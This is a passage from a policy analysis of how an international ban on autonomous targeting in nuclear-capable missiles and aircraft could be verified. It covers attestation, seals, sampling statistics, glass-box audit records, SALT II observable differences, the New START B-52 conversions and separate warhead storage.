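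The random number prevents a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. Göttsche and Glaser's report gives the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that used a replay attack to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

Attestation covers only the software that the component measured. It would not reveal a program that another part of the missile loaded after start-up, or a second computer connected to the steering, so inspectors would still have to check the wiring.

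Inspectors would also have to trust that nobody else had the secret key. If the host made the chip, it might have kept a copy of the key, which it could use to sign a false report on any computer. The inspecting state could make the chip instead, but then the host would have to put an adversary's component inside its missile.

The Air Force uses related technology on its own weapons. Its manual requires nuclear weapon systems to use secure boot, which checks software cryptographically and blocks untrusted software from starting. If the software detects an unauthorised change to its code while running, it must go to a safe state and stop sending signals that could lead to the weapon's use. This suggests the engineering is feasible. But the Air Force decides which programs count as trusted, so secure boot would still start an autonomous targeting program if the Air Force had approved it.

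Several recent proposals would use trusted hardware to verify agreements about AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a mechanism that manufacturers would add to AI chips, with a fully open design that every government could audit. It is meant to act as the trusted third party that rival states otherwise lack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches an agreement in which states install the mechanism in a large share of their data-centre AI chips and use it to check one another's compliance.

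Attestation is harder to use on a missile than in a data centre. A data centre stays in one place and has a network connection, while a mobile missile may spend months in a closed canister with its computer switched off. The owner also has sole access to the missile between inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification, and the same assumption seems prudent for nuclear-capable missiles. Inspections would still be necessary with attestation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects that inspectors would have to visit even data centres to confirm that the mechanisms were present and intact.

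### Seals and enclosures

Inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the cover over the missile's program memory and on the maintenance port through which technicians load software. They would record each seal's unique pattern or number, and on the next visit check that the same seal was still there and intact.

An intact seal is evidence that nobody used the sealed opening, unless someone copied the seal or opened and closed it without leaving a mark. According to Göttsche and Glaser's report, someone with enough skill, time and money can defeat any seal. Seals cost from a few cents to thousands of dollars, and inspectors would presumably want expensive ones for a nuclear-capable missile.

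The host could also leave the seal alone and drill through the side of the box. A tamper-indicating enclosure is meant to reveal this by showing damage anywhere on its surface, or with sensors that monitor the space inside. Cameras pointed at the seal would force a cheating host to defeat two technologies at once, but the host may not want cameras near its missiles.

Inspectors cannot seal the port that crews use to load targets, because the missile would be useless without it. If that port also accepts new software, the host could use it to add autonomous targeting after the inspectors leave. To prevent this, the host would need to provide separate ports for targets and software, or a port whose circuits can write to the target memory but not to the program memory.

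Sealing nuclear-capable weapons is an established practice. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires seals on certain switches, covers and components. Only two-person teams may install the seals, and nobody who stores the seals may be on those teams. If someone finds a broken seal, the unit must keep the weapon under control, investigate, check that the system is intact and then reseal it. Commands must also plan for seals that break by accident during authorised work.

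A treaty would need a similar rule for accidents. Suppose maintenance crews accidentally break 2% of seals a year. With three seals on each of 100 missiles, that is six broken seals a year at a fully compliant base. Treating each one as a violation would soon threaten the treaty, but accepting every excuse would let the host open six missiles a year. Inspectors should therefore examine the software again whenever a seal is broken, which means the host must be willing to reopen the missile at short notice.

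### Memory that nobody can rewrite

Changing a program would take longer if it were in read-only memory, a chip that nobody can rewrite once programmed, because technicians would have to open the missile and replace the chip. If that took a team four hours, ten teams working eight-hour days would need five days to change 100 missiles. Loading new software through a cable might take a team only minutes per missile. Replacing chips would also break seals, and satellites might detect the missiles going to a workshop.

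The processor would have to be unable to run programs from any other memory, because a fixed program could otherwise load a second program and start it. A similar rule in the Air Force manual forbids nuclear weapon software from modifying its own instructions or those of other applications. The manual also treats the settings of reconfigurable circuits as software. On a chip like the Zynq, which combines a processor with such circuits, the host would have to fix those settings as well.

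Read-only memory would also make later comparisons simpler. Some flash memory moves data around so that no part of the chip wears out early. The Air Force manual says that this lowers confidence in verification, and it bans the practice in certain memory unless engineers can test every possible arrangement.

Read-only memory would slow the host's software repairs. If engineers found a fault in the guidance program, they would have to open every missile to correct it, and the inspectors would learn that the missiles had a problem. A state at war may also want to change its software quickly when an enemy finds a new way to jam its seekers. The host would probably accept read-only memory more readily for the short routine that controls access to the target memory, since that routine should rarely need updating.

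### Electromagnetic emissions

A computer gives off faint electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, that vary with the instructions it is running. Mittelsteadt suggests attaching a sensor to a weapon after an inspection and training it to recognise the emissions of the approved software. An unfamiliar pattern would prompt another inspection. The sensor would not read any code, and Mittelsteadt thinks the signals from a complex weapon would be too garbled to show what its software does.

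This is the least proven of the remedies. Mittelsteadt calls the sensor "theoretical". He cites a study in which a similar technique detected malware more than 99% of the time, but the goal was to catch intruders, not changes the owner had made. He also notes that emissions change as chips age and that power lines or radar jammers may disturb the emissions.

The 99% figure does not measure how often such a sensor would raise a false alarm. If sensors checked each of 100 missiles once a day and wrongly reported a change in one check out of a thousand, they would raise about 36 false alarms a year, and each would require a visit. A more basic difficulty is that a program produces emissions only when it runs, so a routine that started only after launch would produce none while the missile was at its base. A stored missile's computer may also be switched off.

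### Whose equipment?

Most of these methods depend on a device that one side must build and the other must trust. As with warhead detectors, the host may fear that an inspector's device copies its secrets, and the inspector may fear that a host's device always reports a match. Here the host also has to worry that the device could disable its missile. Göttsche and Glaser's 2021 report describes the difficulty of satisfying both sides at once as the most serious obstacle to information barriers. It found that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both sides on real nuclear weapons with international inspectors present.

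A device for comparing software would be easier to build in some ways, because it only has to read a memory chip and compute a hash by a published method, and the result is not secret. But it would connect directly to the guidance software and could copy all of it, whereas a radiation detector measures a warhead from outside. The host would therefore have good reason to insist on keeping the device afterwards and letting the inspectors leave with only the hash.

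Nuclear inspectors' methods for checking their equipment would carry over to software. Baker notes that they test instruments with calibration materials, put seals on them and authenticate the data they send. For software, the calibration material could be a memory chip that the inspectors had loaded themselves, so they would already know its hash. They could then change a single bit to see whether the inspection device detected the change. A device rigged to give false results only for the missile's real software would pass this test, so the inspectors would also have to take apart randomly chosen copies of the device.

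An open design helps both sides only if the finished device matches it. The two sides could build the device from common parts bought at random from ordinary shops, so that neither had much chance to tamper with them beforehand. The Air Force's manual similarly requires developers to acquire compilers in ways that prevent sabotage, such as "blind buys" in which the seller cannot tell that the compiler is for a nuclear weapon.

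Permanently attached devices would worry the host most. Mittelsteadt imagines one that occasionally hashes a weapon's code and broadcasts the result. On a mobile missile, which depends on hiding to survive, those broadcasts could reveal the launcher's position. The host would more likely accept a device that stored its results until the next visit, but inspectors would then learn of a change much later.

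Joint development could settle some of these objections before anyone builds the equipment. Altmann suggests that states developing his proposal follow earlier projects on warhead verification, such as the Trilateral Initiative between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the joint work of Britain and Norway. Engineers from both sides would get a chance to attack the same prototype, although inspectors would not yet have a finished device.

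### How many missiles to inspect

Inspectors will rarely have time to examine every missile, so they should choose a random sample. If the host knew which missiles they would pick, it could put the prohibited software on the others.

Suppose a state has 100 missiles, 5 of them non-compliant, and inspectors examine 10. The first missile they pick has a 95 in 100 chance of being compliant. If it is, 94 of the remaining 99 are compliant, and so on for all ten:

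P(all ten compliant) = 95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

The inspectors have about a 42% chance of finding at least one violation. To raise this above 90%, they would have to inspect 37 missiles.

This assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they examine a missile that has one. The table shows how their chances fall if they sometimes miss it, assuming that missing it on one missile does not make them more likely to miss it on the next.

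| Chance of recognising a violation | 1 of 100 non-compliant | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 80% | 8% | 35% | 84% |
| 50% | 5% | 23% | 66% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 34% |

That last assumption is probably too optimistic for software. If all five missiles run the same well-disguised program, inspectors who fail to recognise it once will probably fail every time. If there is a 50% chance that they can recognise the program at all, inspecting all 100 missiles would still give them only a 50% chance of finding the violation. If their chances on each missile were independent, it would be 97%. As long as the device reads the real memory, hash comparisons largely avoid this problem, because even a well-disguised change alters the hash.

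Sampling also assumes that the missiles stay as they are, which is a more reasonable assumption for nuclear warheads. Göttsche and Glaser's report simulates a state with 1,000 declared warheads that hides extra ones at declared sites, while inspectors make 12 short-notice visits a year. Twenty hidden warheads would escape detection for the first year about 85% of the time, but a hundred would do so only about half the time. The inspectors' chances improve with each visit because the extra warheads still exist, even if the state moves them.

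A host can remove prohibited software before inspectors arrive. Suppose it installs the software on all 100 missiles the day after an inspection, and crews can restore the approved version in an hour. If inspectors give nine hours' notice before the next visit, as the INF Treaty allowed, every missile will be compliant when they arrive. Even if they inspect all 100, they will learn almost nothing about what software the missiles carried in the months before the visit.

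Seals would make the sample more informative, because a broken seal stays broken even if the host restores the original software. If the host had opened all 100 missiles, even a small sample would probably reveal it, unless the host had found a way to defeat the seals. But the inspectors would find out only at their next visit, so a state that expected a war within days could break every seal and load the new software before then.

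## Auditing records of human control

Seals and hashes help only if inspectors can first establish that a missile's software lacks autonomous targeting, which Altmann thinks is practically impossible. He proposes checking attacks instead of weapons. The state responsible for an attack would have to show afterwards that a human chose the target and ordered the strike. He and Mark Gubrud worked out the idea in 2013 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Altmann restated it with some additions in 2024.

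Auditing depends on rewording the rule from a ban on autonomous weapons to a requirement that an accountable human decide on each use of force. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, thinks inspectors could verify this requirement, but concedes that verifying a ban as such may be impractical. A state can record each human decision to attack, but has no similar way to document that it hasn't built a weapon.

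### From the command to the audit

Suppose an operator on the ground uses an armed drone to destroy a radar. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The control station records what is on the operator's screen, the commands it receives and sends, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Gubrud and Altmann suggest keeping these codes on physical keys, without which nobody could operate the drone.
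2. When the operator orders the attack, the station saves the recording from just before the choice of target until just after the command. This recording goes into a "black box" that stays with the state.
3. A second device, the "glass box", stores a hash of the recording and the time of the command. The name refers to its open design, since both sides know its hardware and software.
4. The drone carries its own pair of boxes. When it fires, they store the time, the drone's own data and a hash of those data.
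5. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its hash and time stamp over the radio link to the drone's glass box, which stores them as well.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the glass boxes work and copy the hashes and times. The state could also put these on a server for the organisation to download.
7. Later, the organisation asks for the original recordings of certain attacks, computes the hashes again and compares them.

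Altmann rejects live monitoring because it would be too intrusive, could hinder operations and might give an enemy useful information. Instead, the auditing organisation would wait until a recording no longer mattered to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. In the 2013 version, it would request recordings only when it had evidence of a violation. Gubrud suggested a possible quota of random checks in 2014, and Altmann's later version includes both random checks and requests based on evidence. Since the state has to commit to every recording at the time of the attack, it cannot wait to see which ones the auditors want and then prepare those.

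Gubrud and Altmann write that someone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the database would also hold time stamps showing when and how often a state used its weapons. In a war, the enemy would already know most of this. A nuclear force might be more sensitive about the time stamps if they also covered exercises.

A weapon that destroys itself in the attack cannot return with its boxes, so Altmann would have it send its data to the control station just before it strikes. The station would store the data and compute both hashes. The auditors would then lose an independent record, because all the data would be held at the station. To hide an autonomous attack by a drone that returns, a state would have to tamper with boxes in both the drone and the station, since the drone's glass box might have recorded a shot for which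 the station had no command.

Counting the weapons could partly make up for this, because Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all of them. If a state had registered 100 missiles and recorded eight launches, but inspectors found only 90 left, the state would have to account for the other two. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for weapons that destroy themselves when used still need to be worked out. Because missiles are such weapons, they depend on the least developed part of the scheme.

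### What a match proves

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the recording since the glass box stored its hash. A state that learned an hour later that its drone had hit the wrong building could not add an operator to the recording undetected. This is the scheme's main strength, and it does not require trusting the state to be honest after the event.

The state could still have prepared a false recording beforehand. The drone's software might pick a target and prompt the station to issue a command by itself, while the station recorded old footage of an operator's hands. The glass box would store a hash of this recording just as it would for a true one. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. They claim only that the scheme would leave a trail of evidence that is hard to forge. Auditors could look for reused footage, and a forger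 would need someone to lend the operator's and commander's keys, so large-scale forgery would involve many people who might reveal it.

The time stamps show whether the command came before the shot, which is necessary but not sufficient to prove that the command caused it. The drone's software could already have committed to firing and then waited for the operator to press the button. The clocks also have to agree closely. If the drone's clock were one second ahead, a shot fired half a second before the command would appear to have come half a second after it.

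Finding the station's hash in the drone's glass box shows that the two were in contact around the time of the attack, but not that the drone needed the contact to fire.

A hash also cannot show that the operator exercised any judgement. Under Gubrud and Altmann's demanding standard for this, the commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine to recognise the targets, and must otherwise hold fire. They criticise the US Defense Department for leaving it unclear what "selecting" a target requires, and ask whether an operator who is shown only one possible target can just say "Go". The original recordings would be more useful than the hashes, because auditors could see from them if, for example, software had marked 40 vehicles in an hour and the operator had approved each one within two seconds. But the treaty would have to specify how quick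 or how poorly informed an approval can be before it no longer counts as a human decision.

Even an authentic recording of a careful operator shows only one attack. If the weapon also has an autonomous mode, an audit of an attack made with that mode off would not reveal it.

### Development since 2013

Sauer (2013), in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, described the technical part of the proposal as "a first conceptual sketch", and it has apparently advanced little since. Gubrud wrote a year later that the work had not received wide recognition. In 2024 Altmann still listed most of the engineering as future work, including developing the glass boxes and systematically studying how a state might cheat. He thought simulations could come first and that later hardware tests would need states' cooperation.

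A limited search found no trial of the scheme and no published critique devoted to it. The lack of criticism probably reflects inattention more than agreement. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page brief by an international panel on autonomous weapons, surveys the challenges but does not aim to present a verification regime. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is sceptical in general terms. Its report *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons "faces severe political challenges".

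Altmann expects few technical difficulties and negligible extra cost, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks and suitable hashing software is widely used. This seems right for the software, but the glass boxes may be harder, since each side would have to trust a device that spends years on the host's weapons. Existing practice is much less demanding. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes how, under New START, the host could partly dismantle the inspectors' equipment during an eight-hour examination, and stored it between uses. It predicts that more complex equipment for measuring warheads will need stricter checks. A glass box would probably need them too, because the host would have it almost all the time, including in combat.

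There is also no organisation to hold the hashes. In 2026, states had yet to decide at the United Nations whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explained before a vote. Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by giving their hashes to an intermediary they all trust, as a confidence-building measure.

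Altmann argued for acting soon partly because weapons that search an area for targets did "not yet exist", apart from possible early models, so armed forces would have little to give up. The Harpy is hard to reconcile with this claim. The International Committee of the Red Cross also reported in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that autonomous weapons are already in use against missiles, radars and warships, often under human supervision. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles, where a human would be too slow. That exemption would not cover a DF-26 searching for ships, the role in which it is most likely to need autonomous targeting.

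### Nuclear delivery

Gubrud and Altmann considered their model sufficient for weapons designed to attack people and "nonstrategic military targets". They did not claim it would be enough for nuclear forces, and wrote that issues of strategic concern might need "stronger and more specific measures", which they did not work out. The rest of this section is therefore mostly inference from how the scheme works.

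Timing is the most serious problem. An audit months after a nuclear attack fails Nitze's test of timely detection, and a faster audit would not help much, because the attack itself would create the first record of a violation.

The prospect of an audit might still discourage a state from installing autonomous targeting. Gubrud expects the risk of exposure to be a sufficient deterrent, and Kallenborn hopes that punishing violations afterward would at least deter the worst ones. Such deterrence is plausible for conventional drones, which a state uses repeatedly and whose misuse could bring sanctions, but less so for a function that a state means to use only in a nuclear war, when sanctions would concern it little.

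Records might be useful after nuclear use in one situation, where a single missile struck a city instead of the military base its crew had selected and the two governments were still talking. If the attacker had handed over a hash of its launch record before the missile landed, it could then release the record to show that its crew had loaded the base as the target. But the record would not show why the missile went elsewhere, and the government whose city was hit might retaliate before reading it.

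How much an audit could establish also depends on the delivery system. The table applies only if the boxes work and the host has not falsified the records.

| System | Records that survive | What they could show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 fired at an airfield | The launcher's | Who chose the airfield and ordered the launch | Everything the missile did after launch |
| Cruise missile with a data link | The control station's, including what the missile sent back | Every target that an operator chose | Anything the missile did while the link was down |
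| F-35A that returns to base | The aircraft's | When the pilot chose the target and released the weapon | What a released weapon did afterwards |
| Uncrewed bomber that returns to base | The control station's and the aircraft's | Whether a command came before the weapon release | Any autonomous mode that the bomber did not use |

The scheme fits the uncrewed bomber best, because the bomber is closest to the drones that Gubrud and Altmann had in mind. It fits the ballistic missile worst, because without a radio link after launch, the missile could neither receive the station's hash nor send its own data before impact. Auditors could compare the target in the launcher's record with the place the missile hit. A hit on the airfield would be fairly good evidence that the missile had not changed targets. A miss could result from either autonomous targeting or a guidance fault.

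Human control of a cruise missile in flight depends on a communications link, and militaries want autonomy partly so that they can do without one. According to Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink*, supporters of autonomy argue that a weapon that does not need constant communication is harder to detect by its radio signals and cannot be stopped by jamming or hijacking the link. A rule requiring a nuclear-capable cruise missile to keep reporting to its operators would remove these advantages and might help air defences find it.

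### Conventional missions and flight tests

Dual-capable missiles and aircraft also fly conventional missions, exercises and tests. The scheme could contribute most through records of these flights, because auditors could examine them in peacetime, long before any nuclear use.

Hashed records would be especially useful in flight tests, because outside observers can track a missile but rarely know which target its crew loaded. Before the flight, the host could combine the target's coordinates with a secret random number and give the observers a hash of the result. After the missile landed, the host would reveal the coordinates and the number. The observers could then check that both match the hash and compare the coordinates with the point of impact. If operators changed the target during the flight, the control station would record and hash that command too.

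The test would have to give the missile an opportunity to switch targets. A missile would hit the only ship on an empty range with or without autonomous targeting. It would be stronger evidence against autonomous targeting if there were four ships on the range and the missile passed two attractive targets to hit the one its crew had chosen. The observers could also pick the missile at random from an operational base and check its seals before the flight, which would make it harder for the host to prepare a special missile for the test.

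A series of clean audits supports a statistical conclusion. Suppose that software chose the target in a share p of all attacks, and that auditors examine n attacks chosen at random. The probability that they find no autonomous attack is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If software had chosen the target in 5% of the attacks, the probability of 60 clean audits in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. After 60 clean audits, the auditors could be about 95% confident that the share was below 5%, provided the recordings were genuine. After ten, they could be equally confident only that it was below about 26%. Armed drones may carry out 60 attacks in a few days of war, but a nuclear-capable ballistic missile might not make that many test flights in a decade.

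The calculation also applies only to the kind of attack from which the auditors drew their sample. Sixty conventional strikes are weak evidence about a nuclear mission if the missile carries different software for it, and they may be weak evidence even if the software is identical. Suppose a cruise missile waits for its operator's command while the data link works, but chooses its own target once the link has been down for ten minutes. Its owner might well want this function in case an enemy jams the link. In exercises and small wars the link would usually work, so the records could all truthfully show a human choosing the target. In a nuclear war, with satellites and command posts under attack, the link would be much more likely to fail.

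## Replacing the hidden property with a visible rule

A cruise missile that chooses its own targets only after its data link fails could pass every peacetime audit. Negotiators could avoid having to find such a function by basing the treaty on something inspectors can see, such as whether a nuclear-armed aircraft has a crew. But a crew aboard does not guarantee that a human chooses the target, so a state could comply and still have autonomous targeting.

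### Observable differences

American and Soviet negotiators used this approach for bombers in the 1970s. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, limited heavy bombers and set a tighter limit that covered those equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Satellites could photograph a bomber on a runway but not its equipment. The documents in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* set out the negotiators' solution, the "functionally related observable difference", which is a visible feature that indicates whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. An aircraft of a bomber type did not count as a heavy bomber if such features showed that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these features by satellite or other remote observation. The Soviet Union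 promised to give such features to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers.

A "functionally related" difference has to affect what the aircraft can do. A red stripe would make a tanker look different from a bomber, but the tanker could still drop bombs if it had a working bomb bay. A fuel tank built into the bay would be a functional difference. SALT II was less strict about existing bombers. A B-52 without cruise missiles only had to look different from one that carried them, so the US Air Force added a curved fairing where the wing meets the body on the B-52Gs that carried the missiles. The absence of a fairing did not prevent a bomber from launching cruise missiles. START I kept the distinction between types of bomber and let inspectors examine the differences on the ground.

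SALT II also had a rule for missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target, because satellites could not see whether a silo held one. If either side had ever developed and tested a type of launcher for such missiles, every launcher of that type counted as having them. The Soviet Union even agreed to count all the intercontinental missile launchers in two areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, this way. Similarly, once a type of cruise missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, all missiles of that type counted as long-range. Shorter-range missiles were exempt from the limit only if they looked different.

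Under these rules, the parties assumed the worst unless the owner made a difference visible. A treaty on autonomous targeting could similarly treat every missile of a type as autonomous once observers had seen one choose its own target in a test. But outside observers would rarely know why a missile had turned towards a different ship, whereas radar can detect several warheads separating.

SALT II never entered into force, but both governments largely kept to its limits for several years. In late 1986 the United States exceeded one of them by equipping a 131st B-52 with cruise missiles. The visible rule did not prevent this breach but did make it obvious, and Time reported the bomber's arrival at an air base in Texas.

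### Converting the B-52

New START let each side stop counting bombers it had converted so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons. The US Air Force finished its first conversion in the summer of 2015, and Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* noted that the bomber kept all its conventional capabilities. By early 2017 the Air Force had converted 41 B-52Hs, most in the active fleet and the rest in storage. The United States also disabled 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 Trident submarines. As Podvig understood it in *New START controversies* (2018), the United States did this by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut.

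A Russian letter of December 2018, quoted in The War Zone's *What It Will Take To Make The Entire B-52 Fleet Nuclear-Capable*, lists the changes the United States had said it would make to each bomber: removing the "nuclear code enabling switch" and an interconnection box, mounting a plate to inhibit the switch, removing some cable connectors and capping some bundles of wires. The converted bombers also lack two prominent antennas on the rear fuselage, so a photograph is enough to distinguish them from the nuclear-capable ones.

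Before the conversions began, an American general had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the method "has to be approved by both parties to the treaty". In February 2018, as the treaty's limits took effect, Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had met them partly by "unilaterally excluding" the 56 launchers and 41 bombers, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Russia said it could not confirm that the converted launchers and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. The December letter added that Russian inspectors had seen the first converted bomber at an exhibition and still could not verify this. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, made a stronger complaint in an interview reported by Interfax, saying that Russia could not verify that the changes were irreversible.

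The State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) gives the official American reply. It calls the Russian claims false and maintains that the procedures "render the converted items incapable of employing nuclear weapons". The United States had declared the procedures and exhibited the results, as the treaty required, and Russia was free to inspect the converted bombers and launchers. The reply also mentions extra voluntary measures that the two sides had worked out for the submarine launchers, but none for the bombers.

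Podvig reports that the United States argued New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that they remained in place. He first thought Russia probably had a point, because the treaty said the other side must be able to "confirm the results". He became less sure after reading the treaty's list of permitted procedures, because a side could choose any one of them and removing a gas generator seemed to qualify. He also thought no bomber conversion is truly irreversible, because it largely comes down to the socket connecting the weapon to the aircraft, and missing equipment inside the aircraft is harder to verify.

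The US Senate had anticipated the same problem with Russian conversions. When it approved New START in 2010, it required an annual report on whether any conversion procedures had left "ambiguities that could defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty (State Department, *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, 2025).

Later events showed that the bomber conversions were easy to reverse. In 2024 the Air Force estimated that it could restore about 30 B-52s to nuclear use for $4.5 million, or $150,000 each, according to Defense News' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024). An official in the B-52 programme called the work "relatively easy". Congress authorised the Air Force to start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029, according to Scappatura and Tanter's *After New START* (2026). This would raise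 the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76. The long deadline probably reflects maintenance schedules more than the difficulty of the work, since the Air Force expected to do it during planned overhauls. After the treaty expired in February 2026, Global Strike Command confirmed that it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the President ordered it, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

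The American reply depended on continued inspections, which had stopped in 2020. A visible rule on autonomous targeting would face the same difficulty. If a state disabled the function by disconnecting a seeker, the other side would ask how long it would take to reconnect it. Hardware changes can still delay the function's return to use, because technicians have to work on each aircraft or missile.

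### No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or vessels

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, want the United States to declare that it will not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or vessels that can return to base, and to persuade other states to do the same. They exempt missiles because a human who launches a nuclear missile has already decided to carry out a nuclear strike. But a state could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol before anyone had decided to use its weapon. During the patrol, the state would rely on the drone's communications and onboard software to keep control of the weapon.

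Both can fail. In 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver. In 2011 Iran acquired a secret American RQ-170 drone after the drone's operators lost contact with it over Afghanistan. Either accident would have been far more serious with a nuclear weapon aboard.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, argues in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems is warranted until the technology is "better understood and proven". It notes that current technology struggles to identify objects reliably, plan routes without satellite navigation and resist cyberattacks. This ban would cover the dangerous function more directly than Depp and Scharre's rule, but inspectors would have to determine whether a weapon was fully autonomous.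 Under that rule, inspectors need to determine only whether the aircraft is uncrewed and whether it carries a nuclear weapon.

Their rule also meets several of the conditions that Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, associate with successful agreements. The rule is simple, only a few states would have to accept it, and most of them would not be giving up a weapon they already rely on. The main exception is Russia, which is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. Depp and Scharre say it is unclear how Russia intends to use it. If Poseidon can only make a one-way attack, Russia could argue that it is a kind of torpedo and falls outside the rule.

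A supporter of nuclear-armed drones could also argue that operators can recall a drone but not most missiles. This is an advantage while the radio link works. But a war is likely to disrupt communications, and the drone would then have to turn back, wait or attack according to its software.

Inspectors can easily confirm that an aircraft has no cockpit, but it is harder to confirm that it has no nuclear role. Radiation instruments could show that no warhead was aboard on the day of the inspection, or inspectors could look for the wiring that connects a nuclear weapon to the aircraft. But the B-52 dispute shows that the absence of a switch and some cables may not convince the other side. A functional difference would be more convincing. For example, the treaty could require an uncrewed aircraft's weapons bay to be too short for any of its owner's nuclear bombs, and forbid mounts under its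 wings. This would also prevent the aircraft from carrying long conventional weapons.

If an uncrewed aircraft already had a suitable bay and wiring, its owner could break the rule within hours by loading a nuclear bomb. Enlarging a weapons bay would take much longer and might require a new aircraft. In either case, the rule would not cover missiles or crewed aircraft, and an uncrewed aircraft could still choose its own targets on conventional missions.

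### A crew aboard

A treaty could instead require every aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon to have a crew. The two rules are almost the same for an aircraft that has no cockpit, but they differ for one that can fly with or without a crew, such as the American B-21 bomber. Depp and Scharre report that the B-21 will be able to fly uncrewed missions in the future, but that General Robin Rand, then commander of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that it would always have a crew when carrying nuclear weapons. Rand was giving his own view, which Depp and Scharre note was not official policy.

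An inspector who found seats, controls and oxygen equipment in a B-21 would know that people could fly it, but not that they would be aboard on a nuclear mission. Observers might watch a crew board for an exercise, but they would be very unlikely to witness the real take-off, and the Air Force could break the rule by leaving the crew on the ground. A physical requirement would take longer to reverse. For example, the weapons release circuit could have no connection to the flight computer and work only when someone holds down a switch in the cockpit. Inspectors could trace the wires, much as they would check an open verification zone, but the owner might still be able to install a bypass within days.

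The crew's presence does not guarantee that they choose the target. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Humans were in the loop both times, but Depp and Scharre say the operators did not fully understand the automated system and were not effectively in control. A bomber crew who accepted whatever target the computer proposed would satisfy the treaty as well as a crew who checked the target.

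A B-52's crew is also far from the target. The War Zone reports that the Air Force has certified only one nuclear weapon for the bomber, the AGM-86B long-range cruise missile. Once launched, it is an uncrewed missile like any other. The rule is therefore more useful for an F-35A that drops a B61-12 on a target its pilot has chosen than for a B-52.

However, a crew can keep physical control of the nuclear weapon until someone decides to use it. Depp and Scharre consider this the only way to keep nuclear weapons secure on an aircraft that may patrol and return. Security is a good reason to require a crew, though it has little to do with target selection.

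### Warheads stored apart

While a state's nuclear warheads are stored apart from its missiles and aircraft, a targeting error cannot cause a nuclear explosion. A dual-capable missile might still select the wrong ship, but it would carry a conventional warhead. Separate storage would not remove autonomous targeting from any missile, but it would make verifying its absence less urgent.

Inspectors would check that the missile base held no warheads, using radiation detectors where necessary. They could also monitor the exits of the storage site, perhaps with cameras and instruments that recorded every container leaving. They would not need to open a missile's guidance computer or even know whether it had autonomous software. But the host would have to declare where it stored its warheads, and an enemy could use that information to attack them.

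The amount of warning would depend mainly on the distance and on how many teams could install warheads. As an invented example, suppose the storage site is 300 kilometres from a base with 30 dual-capable missiles. A convoy travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would arrive after six hours. If three teams each needed two hours to fit a warhead, the first missiles would be ready after eight hours and the last after 26. If the storage site were next door, the first would be ready after about two hours. A rule that required only "separate" storage would therefore achieve little, because it would allow a site next door.

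States already store some nuclear weapons separately from their delivery systems. Scappatura and Tanter report that the United States has an estimated 500 nuclear cruise missiles for its B-52s, some at bomber bases and the rest in central storage. This made it easier for New START to count each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 missiles. The treaty also limited non-deployed launchers and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that this limit was meant to prevent either side from holding large numbers in reserve for a rapid build-up. A storage rule could similarly limit the vehicles and equipment for moving and installing warheads.

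Separation is most likely to end in a crisis, when the other side would most want it to continue. A government that feared an attack on its storage sites might disperse its warheads early. The other side would see or suspect the convoys and might do the same. Several hours' warning could give governments time to negotiate, but it could also persuade a frightened one to attack before the other side's missiles were ready.

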